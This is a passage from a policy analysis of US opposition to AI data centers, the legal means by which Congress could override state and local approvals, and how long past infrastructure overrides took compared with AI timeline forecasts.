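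### Voters and local governments

In October 2026, 71% of Americans opposed a data center near their home, up from 42% a year earlier, according to Heatmap News polling. Most of the increase came before the summer, as Thubron's *71% of Americans now oppose data centers near their homes* had already reported the same figure in June. Opposition may have stopped rising, since Heatmap's August survey of 2,045 registered voters had put it at 75%, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026).

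Other pollsters found lower figures but the same trend. Politico's *Poll* (2026) found that opposition to a data center within three miles rose from 28% in January to 50% in October. Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* came out three weeks after the November midterm elections. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported in May that 48% of Americans were strongly opposed.

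The tendency to oppose construction near home while supporting it elsewhere does not fully explain these results. In August, 51% of Americans thought new data centers were bad for the country and 20% thought they were good, according to YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026). Another August poll, described in *Boy, Do Voters Hate Data Centers* (2026), found more support than opposition for housing, highways, solar farms and wind farms, but 26% in favor of data centers and 46% against.

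The public objects mainly to local data centers rather than to AI itself. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition to local data centers rose 12 points in four months, to 61%, while the share of people expecting AI to harm the country stayed at 39%. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) cites a CNBC poll in which nearly 55% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI, but only 29% would support a data center within 10 miles. A president could try to please voters who want AI but not a data center nearby by putting data centers on remote federal land.

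These opinions could change again. Fortune (2026) reported that only 8% of Americans knew for sure that they lived near a data center, and Kennedy (2026), in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*, found that many people were still unsure about data centers or unfamiliar with them. A frightening Chinese advance in AI might lead some of these people to support data centers, while higher electricity bills could lead them to oppose them.

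On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, the largest such wave on record according to *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026). All but one went against data centers. Ohio had 21 of the measures. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that five Ohio communities, including Piqua and Urbana, banned data centers outright, and four others banned those using more than 25 megawatts. Such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organized, so the results overstate opposition in a typical town.

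More than 530 counties and towns have restricted or banned data centers, according to NationofChange. This is less than 2% of the country's roughly 39,000 local governments, so developers can look elsewhere, but the restrictions are probably concentrated where they wanted to build. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) estimates that public opposition has stalled or blocked more than $100 billion in projects. Some of that investment may only be delayed or may move to another county.

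Supporting data centers can hurt politicians in elections. In Independence, Missouri, the city council approved a data center by 5–4. Two of the five supporters then lost primary elections, and a third was removed in a September recall, with 68% of voters in favor of removal. In Ohio, Democrat Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after calling the Republican incumbent "the face of data centers".

Opposition has reached state governments too. Lawmakers in New York, Georgia and several other states introduced bills in 2026 to pause data center construction. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Gina Hinojosa, now governor-elect of Texas, called during the campaign for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. Analysts expect Democratic wins in governors' races to slow construction, according to CBS News' *Midterm elections could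 zap the data center buildout, experts say* (2026). But a governor's campaign promise is weaker than a statute, and a pause on new projects may not affect those already under construction.

Trump has accused communities that refuse data centers of choosing poverty, according to TechRadar. So far he has not overridden their decisions, partly because he lacks a clear legal power to do so.

### How far federal law can displace state and local approvals

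Congress could remove most state and local obstacles to large data centers by clearly stating that federal law overrides them, because the centers affect interstate commerce enough for Congress to regulate them.

Interstate gas pipelines are the closest model. Once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves a pipeline, a county generally cannot use zoning to stop it, and the company can condemn private land along the route. States keep their powers under the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act, which is how New York blocked the Constitution Pipeline. The 2026 permitting act significantly curtails that power, according to Heatmap, although a state can still refuse a certificate.

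Data centers have no equivalent federal license, and the Federal Power Act leaves approval of most power plants to the states. Congress would have to create a federal license that replaced local approval, or bar states and counties from blocking certain projects. It could also choose a milder approach, as it did for cell phone towers in 1996. Local governments still decide where the towers go, but they must decide within a reasonable time and cannot ban wireless service.

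Congress cannot order a county to rezone farmland, because the Supreme Court has held that Congress may not command state or local governments to regulate. But it can get the same result by making the county's approval unnecessary. The air permit for a large gas plant is harder to remove because the Clean Air Act requires it. Congress would have to change that federal requirement as well as displace the state's rules.

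A president cannot displace state law by executive order without authority from Congress. The border waiver, which Congress authorized, covers state and local laws as well as federal ones, but no similar statute exists for data centers.

Anthropic's proposal to lease federal land would solve only part of the problem. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987), the Supreme Court let California require a permit from a private company mining in a national forest. The Court assumed that federal law displaced the state's land-use planning there, but not its environmental regulation. A data center on leased federal land could therefore probably avoid county zoning but would still need an air permit.

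The government would have more freedom if it owned the data center, as it owned the war plants. The president can exempt the government's own pollution sources from many Clean Air Act requirements for a year at a time if he finds this is in the country's "paramount interest". The exemption cannot cover the federal emission standards for new turbines or a private company's equipment on leased land. NEPA would also apply to a federally owned data center.

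Congress has been reluctant to displace state authority over AI, even when supporters of doing so cited competition with China. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a budget bill clause that would have discouraged states from enforcing their own AI laws. The clause concerned regulation of AI systems, not construction, but a law overriding county zoning would face many of the same objections from governors and state legislators.

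### The argument that equipment matters more

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in November 2025 that the company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked finished buildings with power. A building can lack power because the company is missing a permit or a turbine. An exemption from environmental review could help with the permit, but as the earlier example of a one-gigawatt campus showed, a company facing a five-year wait for turbines gains nothing from skipping a 30-month review.

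Arnab Datta of the Institute for Progress disagrees that equipment is the main obstacle. In *Compute in America*, he argued that permitting delays caused by the risk of lawsuits were a greater barrier than the availability of energy, and cited the decade it took to approve the Cardinal-Hickory Creek power line in the Midwest. Long power lines are especially exposed to such delays because they cross many properties and often need federal permits. Many data centers with their own gas plants need no federal approval. The 2026 permitting act has also removed much of the NEPA litigation risk that worried Datta.

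IFP treats both problems as serious in its proposal. It warned that the largest turbine manufacturer was reportedly sold out beyond 2030, and proposed using Title I of the DPA to give priority to data centers' orders for turbines and transformers. This would help a few favored projects, but if every AI company received priority, the ratings would lose their value, as they did in 1942, because factories could make only so many turbines.

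The importance of overrides also depends on how many companies can copy xAI and avoid the wait for large turbines by using trailer-mounted ones.

### How long earlier overrides took

The table shows how long each override took to become law, counted from the event that started the final push for it. It covers the main statutory overrides discussed in earlier sections.

| Override | Trigger | Review already complete? | Main sponsor | Vehicle | Vote | Months to law |
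|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska oil pipeline, 1973 | Court ruling on width, February 1973 | Yes | Mike Gravel, for the limits on lawsuits | Right-of-way bill | House 361–14, Senate 80–5 | 9 |
| Tellico Dam, 1979 | Supreme Court ruling, June 1978 | Yes | Tennessee's members of Congress | Spending bill | On the exemption: House 258–156, Senate 48–44 | 15 |
| Border waiver, 2005 | California agency's objection, February 2004 | Only near San Diego | James Sensenbrenner | War spending bill | House 368–58, Senate 100–0 | 15 |
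| Mountain Valley Pipeline, 2023 | Court ruling on endangered fish, February 2022 | Yes, but courts had found defects | Joe Manchin | Debt limit bill | House 314–117, Senate 63–36 | 16 |
| Chip factories, 2024 | Subsidies that brought factories under NEPA, August 2022 | Mostly not | Mark Kelly | Separate bill | House 257–125, Senate without a recorded vote | 26 |
| German gas terminals, 2022 | Russia's invasion of Ukraine, February 2022 | No | Governing parties | Separate bill | Majority included the main opposition | 3 |
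| Building Canada Act, 2025 | US tariffs, March 2025 | No | Carney government | Part of Bill C-5 | House of Commons 306–31 | 4 |

The American overrides took a median of 15 months, but this figure depends heavily on the starting date chosen. The Alaska pipeline's law came 43 months after the first court order that stopped or canceled part of the project, and Mountain Valley's came after 58. Tellico's came 92 months after a judge first halted the project over NEPA in January 1972.

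Germany and Canada acted much faster, but their governments faced sudden foreign threats and could rely on majorities in parliament. The United States can also move quickly in wartime. President Roosevelt signed the Second War Powers Act less than four months after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

Three of the five American laws passed as part of a spending or debt bill that Congress could not easily reject, so the overwhelming votes for some of those bills are weak evidence of support for the overrides. The Senate approved the border waiver 100–0 because the same bill funded troops in Iraq and Afghanistan.

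The three single projects had also gone through environmental review, so supporters could argue that further delay served no purpose. Sponsors of a new data center could seldom argue this. Their reviews, if any, would often be state air permits or county hearings, and the county might already have voted against the project.

### Attempts that failed

The table includes only successes, which makes overrides look quicker and easier than they are. At least three other American efforts failed.

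In July 1979, during a gasoline shortage, President Carter asked Congress for an Energy Mobilization Board that could speed up important energy projects. The House and Senate passed different versions, and their negotiators agreed on a compromise that would have allowed waivers of some federal laws. In June 1980 the House voted 232 to 131 to send the compromise back, and the plan died. Republicans objected that it threatened states' rights, and many Democrats objected that it would weaken environmental laws. A board for AI projects could face the same combination of opponents.

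Congress also tried to approve the Keystone XL oil pipeline from Canada. In November 2014, a bill fell one vote short of the 60 it needed in the Senate. Both chambers passed another early in 2015, but President Obama vetoed it, and the Senate failed to override the veto. The State Department had already finished its environmental study, but that was not enough without the president's support.

The third effort was a March 2026 House Judiciary Committee draft that would have protected data center permits from courts. It never became law, and Congress passed a general permitting act instead.

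Five of these eight efforts succeeded, or five of ten if Manchin's two earlier failures with the Mountain Valley Pipeline count as separate attempts. The true success rate is probably much lower, since most bills die without a vote and leave little trace.

Including the three failed efforts also raises the median time to an override, from 15 months for the five successes to about 21 months for all eight. This assumes that each failure counts as a longer wait than any success. With so few cases, the difference matters less than the fact that many efforts never produce a law.

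### Comparing these delays with AI forecasts

On November 10, 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its AI timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

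An ordinary American override would come too late to affect those milestones. If an obstacle arose in December 2026 and Congress took the median 15 months, the law would pass in March 2028. Even if Congress acted in four months, as it did after Pearl Harbor, a campus that then took two years to build would open in spring 2029.

A fast override could still help in 2027 if a campus was nearly finished and lacked only a permit. Tellico and Mountain Valley were mostly built when Congress intervened. Construction of the Alaska pipeline had not begun at that stage, and its first oil came more than three and a half years after the law. Demand for data centers would also continue after AI began to automate research. In *AI 2027*, the leading company has AI researchers working at many times human speed, but a shortage of computing power for experiments slows them.

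The forecasts are uncertain. Less than three months before the update, even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much as the group now estimates. The update's main evidence was an estimate by the research organization METR of how fast one company, Anthropic, was advancing. Simple extrapolations in the same article put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. If AI develops more slowly than the group expects, Congress will have more time to pass an override before the milestones arrive.

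Short timelines could also give a government less reason to hurry data centers, if it accepted both the forecast and the advice of Lifland and colleagues. They call for a pause or a substantial slowing of frontier AI, followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to make such systems safe.

### Evidence that would favor each view

A law exempting data centers within about four months of an AI security shock would be evidence that governments will grant overrides quickly. So would a waiver like the one for border barriers, if Congress included it in a must-pass bill such as the next renewal of the Defense Production Act. Without a new law, the defense secretary could use the national security clause of the Endangered Species Act for a power plant that serves data centers. If Congress rejected an exemption even after being alarmed by a major Chinese advance,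 that would be strong evidence against fast overrides.

State moratoria that the federal government leaves in place would be evidence that public resistance is effective, as would members of both parties removing data center exemptions from larger bills. Local bans alone are weaker evidence, because developers can move to another county. If opposition fell once utilities made data centers pay for their own power, that would suggest the resistance was less durable than it appeared in the 2026 elections.

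If equipment is the main obstacle, we would expect fully approved campuses to stand unfinished or without power, and projects with exemptions to open no sooner than similar projects without them. Turbines sitting in storage while their owner waits for a county vote would suggest that approvals are the bigger obstacle.

If a year passed without any override, either effective resistance or a shortage of equipment could explain it. Companies' requests would help distinguish the two. If they lobby hard for exemptions and lose, opposition is probably stopping them. If they ask mainly for turbines, transformers and grid connections, they probably don't think an exemption would help much.
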